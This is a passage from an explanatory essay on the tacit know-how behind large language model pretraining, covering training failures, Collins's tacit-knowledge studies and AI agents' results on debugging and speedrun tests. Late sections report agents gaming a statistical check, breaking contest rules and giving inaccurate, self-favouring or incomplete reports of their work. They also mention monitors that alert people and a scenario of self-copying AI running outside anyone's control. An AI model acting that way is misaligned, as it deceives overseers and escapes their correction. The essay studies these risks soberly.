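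The best-known surprise was a bug that caused a crash once every hundred to thousand steps. The engineer called it "very easy to dismiss", because restarting would get past it. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* and ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* both attribute the bug to the PyTorch function that adds up numbers. OpenAI had written its own code for most operations and used PyTorch's only in corner cases where speed hardly mattered. The engineer describes crashes, while Weights & Biases describes calculations that silently went wrong.

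Such a bug could survive testing. If every GPU is equally likely to trigger it, a test on a hundredth of the cluster would crash only once in 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Most tests are shorter than that, and an engineer who saw a single crash could reasonably blame the hardware.

Experience helped the team more with investigating surprises than with preventing them. The team had built tools to distinguish hardware faults from corrupted data, mistakes in the training method, and race conditions (bugs that depend on the order in which processes finish). It also treated an unexplained crash as unacceptable even when the run could survive it. The engineers still couldn't tell at a glance which warning signs mattered. One said that things that looked really bad turned out to be fine about half the time.

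### Inexperience, scale or new hardware?

A surprise came from inexperience if a team that had trained a model at this scale before would probably have avoided it on the same equipment. By that test, several of the problems have more than one cause.

| Surprise | Main source | What might have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open's router stayed in FP32 | Inexperience | Measuring speed on one node |
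| Upstage saved too rarely | Inexperience | A published formula |
| Solar Open took eight hours to start | Inexperience and scale | Reading the loading code, or timing starts on more nodes |
| Solar Open slowed down on 60 nodes | Scale | Adding nodes in smaller stages |
| GPT-4.5 crashed once in many steps | Scale | Longer tests on more GPUs |
| B200 software didn't work | New hardware | Waiting for updates |
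| MareNostrum 5 had faulty GPUs | New hardware | Longer stress tests before training |

Some of these judgements are debatable. An experienced engineer can also forget to convert a number back to a shorter format, but would probably have looked for the lost speed sooner. The instability of the largest K2-Horizon model is harder to classify, because that model differed from the others in design as well as size.

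Problems with new hardware disappear as suppliers fix their software and operators remove bad parts, but each generation of GPUs can bring new ones. Problems of scale seem to become manageable for a team that has already solved them. Weights & Biases reports that, after GPT-4.5, OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with "far fewer people". That team would have OpenAI's code, its diagnostic tools and colleagues who remember the original run. An outside team of the same size would first have to rebuild much of this.

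## How much of this know-how has been written down?

A team outside the leading laboratories has only what others have published and what it can work out itself. How far that would get the team depends on how much of the skill is tacit, a word people use to mean several different things.

### What "tacit" means

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a million but usually can't say how they recognize it. Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the remark is ambiguous. It could mean that people can't tell everything they know at any one time, or that words could never express some of what they know.

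The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort, according to Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's 2010 book. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that others need it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part, as children do when they learn what is polite to say in their language. Collins considers the relational kind the easiest to make explicit and the collective kind the hardest.

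Polanyi did write down a rule for riding a bicycle. A rider who is tipping over by an angle α at speed v should steer into a curve of radius r, where

r ∝ v² / α

At twice the speed, a cyclist should steer a curve with four times the radius. Nobody can ride by doing this calculation, but a robot with faster reactions might. Collins infers that this part of cycling is not so tacit after all. Thornton objects that what a robot can do has no bearing on how a person knows something. For pretraining, what a machine can do may matter more than this philosophical dispute. A spike detector can compute the median of the last few thousand losses at every step, which no engineer watching a loss curve could do.

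Collective tacit knowledge is the most disputed kind. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins mistakes a logical requirement for a fact about groups, and that an account of how individuals learn to understand one another would explain just as much. A newcomer would have to work alongside experienced people on either view, so a training team doesn't need to settle the question.

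### Building a laser from written instructions

Collins developed his ideas by studying the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and later at five in North America. None of the scientists had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked at one. Four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period.

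Collins explained one reason in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser's circuit diagram doesn't show how long the lead between the capacitor and the electrode should be. People who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead so long that its inductance, or resistance to rapid changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

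Instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group couldn't machine the electrodes and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Two other groups built working lasers with simpler methods: a British one filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

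Several laboratories withheld some of the missing knowledge because they saw each other as competitors. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves that its authors have done something but never enables anyone else to do it.

Thornton raises a different objection. In the early days, nobody knew that the length of the lead mattered. Scientists who copied a working laser got a short lead without knowing why they needed one, so it is odd to call this knowledge, tacit or otherwise.

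That objection is encouraging for a team that wants to learn pretraining from public sources, because the team can copy code exactly. A public training program has to specify Adam's ε and the initial size of the embeddings, even if its developers never thought about them, whereas a circuit diagram can leave out the length of a lead. Someone who copied the code of Arcee's Trinity run would also copy the bug that switched off z-loss. But the code doesn't include the cluster it ran on, which is the source of much of the trouble in large runs.

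### Could people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* that skills decay unless people practise them and pass them on, whereas documents can survive indefinitely. If designing nuclear weapons depends on such skills, a long enough halt, perhaps two generations, could "uninvent" the weapons. People could build them again, but they would have to reinvent much of the process.

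The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and studied how the weapons spread. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken.

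Dennis adds an American case in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Its designers could read everything the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device.

Neither case isolates the effect of missing skill. The Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Livermore's designers were trying new designs and materials, so they weren't simply copying their colleagues' work.

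MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves give three reasons for caution. Later teams know the task is possible, which helps them persist. They can learn related skills elsewhere, for instance in nuclear power. And a crude weapon might need much less skill than the ones governments have built. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the US government asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Their design is evidence that a bomb can be designed on paper without tacit knowledge, but they didn't have to build anything.

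Laboratories pretrain models constantly, so forgetting how to do it is not yet a concern. But as with nuclear weapons, good documents may not be enough to copy a success. Even here the comparison is imperfect, because nuclear tests are rare and expensive, while a team can train a small model in a day and watch the loss at every step. The team can therefore regain many skills by trial and error, though not those needed only for a full-size run.

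Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The published training runs fit this description well. The OPT and Upstage teams lost time to false starts and slow launches, but both finished their models.

### Which training skills are tacit?

Pretraining requires almost no physical skill, so Collins's somatic tacit knowledge hardly matters here. The table sorts five skills by how a newcomer could acquire them. The middle column is partly a guess, because outsiders can't see what laboratories keep private.

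| Skill | Written down | Writable, but mostly private | Learned mainly by practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings | Usual values for Adam, scaling rules, how to run a sweep | Frontier laboratories' own sweeps | Choosing when the tests are noisy or disagree |
| Reading a loss curve | Spike detectors, signs of known faults | Curves from failed runs | Noticing that a falling loss is still too high |
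| Finding a bad node | Paired tests, majority votes, rules for error messages | Thresholds and repair histories for particular clusters | Little, once the hardware is familiar |
| Deciding how far to roll back | Examples from PaLM, OPT-175B and K2-Horizon | Most records of rollbacks | Recognizing when rollbacks won't fix the cause |
| Coordinating a team | A few accounts of how teams worked | Incident reviews, instructions for engineers on call | Knowing whose judgment to trust, and when to stop a run |

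A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), helps explain why knowledge that could be written down stays unwritten. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals could keep vibrating for an extraordinarily long time, but nobody in the West could reproduce the measurement until a Glasgow group succeeded in 1999, after several exchanges of visits. Collins used the case to list the kinds of knowledge that pass between people who work together. Three of them appear clearly in the training record.

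Teams conceal some knowledge, often including their scripts for checking machine health. In other cases, the expert doesn't realize the learner needs to be told something, and the learner doesn't know to ask. The OPT team, for instance, didn't know to ask about BF16. Sometimes even the experts don't know which part of their method is important, as with the six changes behind Arcee's successful run.

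Publication can solve the first of these problems. It helps with the second if the document describes mistakes as well as methods, because a newcomer who reads about a failure learns what to ask. The third needs experiments, because nobody has the knowledge yet. Much of the apparent art of rolling back may fall under this third problem, since even the K2-Horizon team had little to guide its choice of how far back to go. An experienced engineer may guess better than a novice, but the published runs don't show by how much.

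Coordination is closest to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. After working with the Moscow team for a few days, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that its results were correct, although they had not seen any of the high measurements themselves. They kept trying through months of failure because they trusted the team. A training team must also judge whom to trust when one engineer wants to stop an expensive run and another thinks the problem will pass. Team members can't learn from a handbook whose instincts have been right before, even if it specifies who decides.

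### What a newcomer can read

Stas Bekman's handbook on machine-learning engineering is a good place to start. It covers hangs, number formats, storage, job schedulers, checkpoints and training instability. It also explains how to debug with tiny models and simulate several nodes on one machine, so a newcomer can practise some of the work without a cluster.

ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a page from a copy of the handbook, calls logbooks one of the best sources on instability and hyperparameters. It lists six public records of training runs:

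- BigScience's experiments before BLOOM, from 2021
- BLOOM, OPT-175B and the Chinese-English model GLM-130B, from 2022
- IDEFICS-80B, a model that handles images and text, and BloombergGPT, a finance model, from 2023

The copy dates from February 2024, so it can't include anything more recent. Since then, teams have published more of the data behind their runs and fewer diaries. The K2-Horizon release lets readers count the spikes on branches the team discarded, which a diary would probably have summarized in a sentence. Marin publishes its mistakes along with its recipes. Hugging Face's playbook is closer to a textbook, and explains how the SmolLM3 team made its choices and why it had to restart.

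In August 2026, Foreman taught a course at Argonne National Laboratory for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model. In a lesson that would have been useful to Upstage, Foreman explains that when tens of thousands of Python processes start together, each one looks for the same small files on the shared storage system, and the service that tracks file locations can't keep up. Foreman's remedy is to copy the software to a few nodes, which pass it on to others until every node has its own copy. This takes less than 13 minutes on all of Aurora, Argonne's largest machine.

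The course also covers Argonne's failed attempt to train an 80-billion-parameter model on 512 nodes with three different optimizers. The runs produced invalid numbers at steps 5, 9 and 14, and the last run alone used about 6,100 node-hours. The optimizer that failed first had looked the safest in short tests of different learning rates. Teams that rely on such tests, as the course advises, should use them to rule out bad settings, not as proof that a setting will last.

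Foreman blames BF16 arithmetic in such a wide network because all three optimizers failed similarly. That is reasonable evidence of a shared cause, but it doesn't show that the cause was the number format. The course recommends a longer warmup and gradient clipping. It reports stable training in one configuration, but its list of production runs still shows the 80-billion-parameter model as failed.

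### Fixes that live in code

Much of what has been written down is in software that people use without reading the code. Dennis describes the same development in biology. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, and users only had to learn how to operate it.

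Restarting a failed run has changed in a similar way. One night in May 2026, a job on Aurora stopped producing output after step 37, with no error message. After 30 minutes without output, Foreman's software stopped the job, replaced one node and started again. The job then ran until its time slot ended, at step 296. The software had simply replaced the first node, with no evidence that it was faulty. The job got past the fault without anyone needing to understand it or learning what had caused it.

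Code also changes quickly. Argonne keeps its own version of a public training framework, adapted for Intel processors, and merged outside changes into it 46 times in seven weeks. Any of these merges could have altered the results. After each merge, the engineers run 50 steps with fixed random numbers and check that the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use match an earlier run exactly. The test is easy to copy, and it lets a team use other people's fixes without understanding each one.

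Foreman separates the lessons that should work elsewhere from those that each team must relearn. The exact-match test, spare nodes and regular benchmark tests should carry over. On a new system, teams need to recheck the settings for communication between processors, whether to compile the model, and whether an optimizer is stable in low precision.

### What the record leaves out

Abandoned runs are the largest gap in the written record, because teams usually have no reason to write a report unless they finish a model. OPT's run 11 is public mainly because run 12 succeeded. Even when a run succeeds, failures on the branches its team discarded may go unreported.

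This makes remedies hard to judge. Suppose that 100 teams train similar models, 80 of them use a certain safeguard, and 40 percent of the runs succeed with or without it. Then 32 of the 40 successful runs will have used the safeguard. If only the successful teams publish, readers will see that four out of five successful runs used it, and may well conclude that it works. To see that it has no effect, they would also need to know about the 60 failed runs, which used it at the same rate.

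Most of the frontier laboratories' incident records are also unpublished. OpenAI's engineers described a few problems with GPT-4.5 in a conversation, which is much less useful than a log with times, measurements and failed fixes. Meta published the causes of Llama 3's interruptions, but not a day-by-day account like OPT's. These laboratories run the largest jobs, so outsiders know least about the problems that appear only at that scale.

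Advice for new hardware comes late because someone has to run into the problems first. On Aurora, the communication library for Intel's processors ignored the setting that should have ended a hung job. One job stopped making progress at step 803, but the monitoring software still showed it as running. Argonne could not have learned about this from an NVIDIA cluster's logbook. Older logbooks, meanwhile, contain a lot about keeping FP16 stable, which few teams still need to know for pretraining.

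The written record therefore makes large runs look more reliable than they are, because it omits the failures. It also makes some parts of the work look harder than they now are, because it still includes problems that better tools have solved.

### Has publication removed the barrier?

The most careful attempt to measure the effect of know-how is Ben Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), which studied how models like GPT-3 spread after OpenAI described the original in May 2020. Cottier found that the main obstacle to building such a model was access to computing power, followed by acquiring the necessary expertise. DeepMind had a better model within about seven months, but two years passed before Meta released OPT-175B, the first explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that Cottier counted as successful. Later evidence suggested that OPT-175B was clearly weaker than GPT-3.

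In *Publication decisions for large language models*, Cottier estimates how much time teams would have saved if OpenAI had published its training code. The estimate for Meta is two weeks, with a 90 percent confidence interval of one to six weeks. For EleutherAI, a research collective that trained a 20-billion-parameter model, it is two months, with an interval of one to six months. Cottier attributes the difference to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. These are one researcher's judgments about a hypothetical, but they suggest that code can replace some experience and that less experienced teams gain the most from it.

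Cottier also found in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (2022) that replication had become much cheaper because of better GPUs, published information and open software. The estimated computing cost of the final run fell from about $12 million for GPT-3 to $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Newer GPUs could account for up to a sixfold saving, so most of this sevenfold drop may not be due to know-how. The estimates of total cost also don't show how much trial and error each team needed, because they rely largely on a rule of thumb that a whole project uses about three times as much computing as its final run.

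People who think tacit skill is still a serious barrier can point to how often capable teams run into problems that others have already described. The GeoGalactica team relearned OPT's lesson about FP16 two years later. Argonne's engineers knew the research on learning rates and batch sizes but still lost an 80-billion-parameter run within 14 steps. Frontier teams also face problems that no document covers, because they keep changing their designs and hardware. One researcher at an industrial laboratory told Cottier that a team learning to develop a large model from scratch might need around ten times as much computing power for its experiments as for the final run. If so, a newcomer can avoid only some mistakes by reading, and each of the others uses expensive GPU time.

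The opposing case begins with the fact that much of the work has already disappeared. BF16 removed the need for loss scaling, software now restarts failed jobs that once needed an engineer, and Moonshot published the method behind its spike-free run. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) make a more general argument in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. They question how freely economists use the word "tacit", and argue that people often leave knowledge unwritten because writing it down isn't worth the cost. On that view, handbooks should multiply and tools should improve as more teams want to train models, which has happened since 2022.

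People also spread know-how that documents leave out when they change jobs. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often couldn't build one from the published papers. According to Dennis, the physicist Merle Tuve solved the problem by hiring a graduate of the Berkeley group that had invented it. Anthropic's founders included several of the people who had built GPT-3. Such moves lower the barrier for a company that can recruit these people, but they also suggest that the recruits know things the papers don't contain.

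The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. A team that copies a proven design, on hardware that others have used for a year or two, can take most of its settings and much of its troubleshooting from public sources, but a team trying a new design on new hardware will need skills that nobody has had time to write down. The evidence that public sources can take a team that far is weaker than it looks, because technical reports rarely include the engineers' work history. If the teams behind the smoothest runs included veterans of earlier ones, their success doesn't show what a team without that experience could do with the same documents.

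## How much of this work can AI systems do?

A language model was probably trained on many of the public handbooks, papers and logbooks about pretraining. It therefore starts with more of the written record than any newcomer, but it may not be able to use it on a real run.

AI systems have done a small part of this work for years. At Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023, GPT-4 read the logs of failed jobs when no existing rule matched the error. Current models work as agents, which run commands, read the results and choose the next step, sometimes for days. Developers have tested them mostly on finding bugs and tuning small training runs. These tests rarely use more than eight GPUs per run, so many of the problems of a large run can't appear in them.

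### Bugs that took researchers days

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes five tests of what the company calls AI self-improvement, the ability to do AI research and engineering.

One test consists of 41 real bugs that arose in OpenAI's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Astra scored 78.05 percent, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. That was higher than the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability, the level below Critical in its risk framework. Because the test is small, Astra's true success rate on similar bugs could be anywhere from about 63 to 88 percent, assuming these 41 were a random sample.

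Debugging often means searching a lot of code and data without building anything new, which suits a model that reads quickly. A capable agent might well have found the duplicated random seed in SmolLM3's code if someone had asked it to look, but the team had trained on a trillion tokens before they had a reason to ask.

OpenAI's test mostly skips that stage because it uses bugs that researchers had already found. But in six tasks, the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without a hint about what to look for. These tasks are closer to the SmolLM3 problem, but six are too few to measure the skill well. The test also can't include bugs that OpenAI's researchers never noticed.

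The debugging test belongs to a set that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, partly to replace an older test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Some of the older test's problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret. If a quarter of the problems were impossible, for example, a perfect model would score 75 percent and appear to have a weakness. People solved all 41 bugs in the debugging test, though they may have had information that the model lacked, such as a colleague's memory of a recent change.

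OpenAI's overall rating has risen since then. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High in AI self-improvement in July (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), and neither did GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, the first model OpenAI has released externally that does (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

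The rating covers AI research and engineering in general. A model could receive it for speeding up coding and small experiments, so it is only weak evidence that the model could keep a large pretraining job running.

### Tuning a model on one GPU

Another of OpenAI's tests, called NanoGPT, involves pretraining itself. The agent receives one H100 GPU and a working program that trains a small language model. It can change the code and the hyperparameters, and its goal is to reach a target level of prediction quality in the shortest possible training time. The score is the fraction of the original time it saves:

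score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

A score of 0.5 means that training takes half as long as the baseline. The best human solution scores 0.7238, so it trains about 3.6 times as fast. Further gains are harder than they look from the score, because an agent has to remove more than a quarter of the remaining training time to get from 0.72 to 0.80.

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. However, OpenAI warns that the result "does not demonstrate the ability to design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". (To derisk a run is to find its likely problems in advance, usually with smaller tests.)

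The warning matters because an agent that spends a day on one GPU will almost certainly never see a hardware failure. It also has no other GPUs to wait for, no gradient exchange that can hang, and no pipeline to balance. By contrast, Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* quotes an OpenAI vice president saying the company used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra. If they had all worked on one synchronous job, it would have been interrupted about every 30 minutes at Llama 3's failure rate per GPU.

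In a third test, KernelGen 1P, the agent writes kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. The chip is one that OpenAI designed, and the agent works from reference materials and tests of correctness and speed. It has to understand unfamiliar hardware, as Upstage's engineers did when they patched software for the new B200. OpenAI says that Astra performs strongly on this test.

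This ability could be especially useful on new hardware, which has no logbooks yet. An agent that can learn from a manual and repeated measurements needs less advice from people who have used the chip. But a kernel could pass these short tests and still contain a rare bug like the one that crashed GPT-4.5's training.

### Ten thousand small runs

In a longer test, the AI company Prime Intellect let two coding agents use the idle GPUs on its cluster for about two weeks (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7.

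The agents' task came from a public contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, in which people train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed validation loss in as few steps as possible. They could change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and some other hyperparameters, but not the data or the network's design. Time per step doesn't count, so a method that needs fewer but slower steps still wins.

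The agents completed about 10,000 runs in roughly 14,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 GPU-hours per run. The human record was 2,990 steps. Codex reached 2,950, and Claude reached 2,930, which is about 2 percent fewer than the record.

The agents made this progress mostly by combining and tuning ideas that people had already published. In one session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and none of the many ideas the agents proposed improved on the baseline.

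The agents also missed connections between existing ideas. NorMuon and MuonEq are closely related variants of the Muon optimizer. Both normalize the update, NorMuon after Muon's central calculation and MuonEq before it, but Codex tested MuonEq about 74 hours after NorMuon. Claude learned of another variant, which became part of its best recipe, only because Claude had stopped working and Prime Intellect restarted it in a new session, which downloaded the latest public entries. Neither agent reliably checked for new entries during a session.

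Claude's most obvious failure was that it kept stopping. It was instructed to keep working without asking for input, but in the first session it spent about 22 hours idle after stopping on its own. At one point it said it had run out of options and waited two and a half hours until a person told it to continue. It still had options, since later sessions cut that session's best result from about 3,100 steps to 2,930, though with the help of newer public entries.

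Codex was almost never idle, but it could spend hours on small variations of the same settings. On a large run, idling and repetition would both be expensive. If an agent stopped watching, a hang could leave thousands of GPUs idle. An agent that kept repeating itself might behave like the K2-Horizon monitor, which kept resuming from a bad checkpoint and left an engineer to decide whether to go back to an earlier one.

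People intervened about 100 times, or roughly seven times a day. Most interventions were only checks on what the agents were doing. In the others, people stepped in because an agent had broken the contest rules, fixated on one method or needed a restart. One important early correction came after the agents treated beating 3,500 steps as the goal, despite written instructions to keep improving on each new record.

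The agents also misjudged experiments. When they tried a new optimizer, they sometimes adjusted its special settings before finding a suitable learning rate, then dropped the optimizer because it performed badly. The OPT team's test of SGD had a similar flaw. Codex also ended some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, so it never measured their final loss.

Both agents kept adding components to their recipes, and only about 5 percent of the runs tested removing any. Yet one thorough round of removals and retuning improved Claude's record by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

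Prime Intellect describes the experiments as informal and treats the results as a lower bound on what agents could do. The company then ran a larger experiment with newer models.

### Eight days without internet access

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the same contest. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs, and the longest run lasted more than eight days. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't copy the newest public entries.

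They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. By then, the human record had fallen to 2,600. Prime Intellect measured how much of that gap each agent closed:

share of gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

The table shows selected results for each model's best run.

| Model | Best after 24 hours (steps) | Final best (steps) | Share of gap closed | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
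| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed about 41 percent of the gap on the first day and doubled that over the following week. The runs had different lengths, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal amounts of time, experiments or output. The 18 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra.

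In the first experiment, GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps with access to public entries and Claude's notes. In the second, it had neither and got only to 3,234. It also had much less time, which explains part of the difference, but much of its earlier success probably came from other people's ideas and Claude's.

The stronger models differed from the weaker ones mainly in how they handled noisy results. A recipe's loss varies slightly with the random seed, so a lucky run can look like an improvement. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official target of 3.28. That margin reduced the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. Prime Intellect added such rules because earlier agents had exploited the statistical test by drawing extra samples.

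Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 of those 62, the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss a little, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. This change is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on the same seed and detect a smaller improvement with the same amount of compute.

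The weaker models often rejected an idea after testing it on one seed, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful method this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and retested failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find useful single changes, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

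This is direct evidence about choosing settings when tests are noisy, a skill people learn mainly by practice. The best agents had some of that skill, at least when repeating an experiment took few resources.

Kimi K3 provides a good example of how an agent can combine theory with experiment. Muon tries to make an update equally strong in every direction. To do this, it passes the strength x in each direction through a polynomial several times:

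x → ax + bx³ + cx⁵

The standard coefficients are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. They raise small values quickly but don't settle at exactly 1, so a value of 1 becomes about 0.70 after one pass. Kimi K3 wrote a small simulation and found coefficients of about 2.363, −2.168 and 0.806, which leave a value of 1 almost unchanged. In theory these give a cleaner update, but the model being trained did worse when the agent tried them, and the agent revised its hypothesis.

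Kimi K3's new coefficients have a drawback that a person can check by hand. After four passes, they raise a value of 0.01 only to about 0.31, while the standard coefficients raise it to about 1.09. This may explain the result, but the calculation doesn't prove that it does.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful ingredients all resembled published ones, which the models may have seen during their own training. Prime Intellect also told the agents that a better method existed, the same advantage that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe for later builders of nuclear weapons. A standard prompt repeated the goal whenever an agent got stuck, so the runs don't show whether the newer models would have kept going without that prompt.

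The results also favour the agents because Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model, kept the best after 24 hours and extended it if it looked promising. A team with one cluster and one frontier model to train can't pick the best of three attempts.

### Can the team trust the agent's report?

If an agent looks after a run overnight, engineers will learn what happened mostly from its report. In Prime Intellect's first experiment, some of the agents' reports were wrong. Claude stated that Codex had never repeated its results with different random seeds, but Codex had, under different file names. A separate Claude agent that monitored progress listed Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. It ignored the 2,949-step run because Codex hadn't saved it to the shared record, though it counted Claude's unsaved runs.

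Both errors favoured Claude. Prime Intellect suspects that Claude tends to overvalue its own work, but it presents this as an impression, and a few examples can't establish a consistent bias. People found the errors only because they checked the data.

OpenAI reports a related weakness in its newest models. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. During a training run, such an omission could mislead the team for days. The OPT engineers spent six restarts on a setting that had never changed, even though they were trying to report their work accurately.

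Independent measurements can catch some of these errors. In Prime Intellect's second experiment, a program that the agents couldn't edit determined whether each record was valid. A training team could similarly have separate software log the loss, the optimizer's settings and the checkpoint in use. The logs would show whether an agent had lowered the learning rate, but not whether it had noticed a problem and failed to mention it.

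Inside OpenAI, an automated system monitors all work in which Astra uses tools and alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI introduced these controls to prevent misaligned behaviour rather than to improve training, but because of them, even successful internal work by Astra wouldn't show how it performs without supervision.

### Why a small run is an easier job

The agents in Prime Intellect's first experiment used about 14,000 GPU-hours. At Llama 3's failure rate, the expected number of hardware or software interruptions in that much work is about 0.3. Fable 5's run of 8.7 days on eight GPUs would have had about a 3 percent chance of one. Even though these experiments lasted for days, they provide almost no evidence of how an agent handles broken hardware.

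They also let agents learn from thousands of attempts. A poor choice used an hour or two of GPU time and could be reversed immediately. In contrast, the K2-Horizon team's deepest rollback on its largest model discarded about 140 billion tokens of training. A few rollbacks that large would have lost the team a lot of compute and given an agent little to learn from. A skill that depends on many quick, reversible attempts may not carry over to a run that happens once.

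Other tests also suggest that current agents can keep working on a difficult problem for more than a day. In a security test described in the GPT-6 Astra system card, Astra searched a web browser for unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. The experts supervised the work for safety but gave no technical ideas. However, Astra had a clear goal and could test whether an attack worked, while an engineer watching a slightly high loss may not know for weeks whether there was a problem.

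OpenAI's public statements go further than these results. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted Astra's release with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that works largely on its own and does most paid jobs better than people. Running a large pretraining job is valuable work, but given OpenAI's own caveat about the NanoGPT test, that result, at least, can't show that AI meets this definition for such work.

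A better test could use hundreds of GPUs rather than 100,000. Researchers have already tested diagnostic software at that scale by causing faults on purpose. Meta, for example, caused roughly 1,500 hangs on jobs with hundreds of GPUs. Researchers could put an agent in charge of a job that size for several weeks, introduce hangs, slow nodes and wrong numbers at random times, and measure how much useful training it completed. The test would also need long periods without faults, to see whether the agent interfered with a healthy run.

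Decisions about loss spikes are harder to test this way, because many spikes don't appear in small models. Researchers could use the K2-Horizon records to show an agent the measurements up to the start of a spike, then ask it whether to wait, restart or roll back, and how far. But the records show only what followed the action taken. If the agent chose to go back 500 steps where the run had gone back 3,500, someone would have to repeat that part of the training to find out whether the agent's choice was right.

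## What would an AI population without a lab lack?

The agents in these tests worked on a company's own GPUs, and people could restart or correct them. Some researchers worry about a scenario with no such supervision, in which copies of a model run on computers outside anyone's control and keep making more copies. A population that could only copy itself would fall further behind the leading laboratories with each new release, so the danger would be greater if it could also pretrain a better successor.

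### What the scenarios leave out

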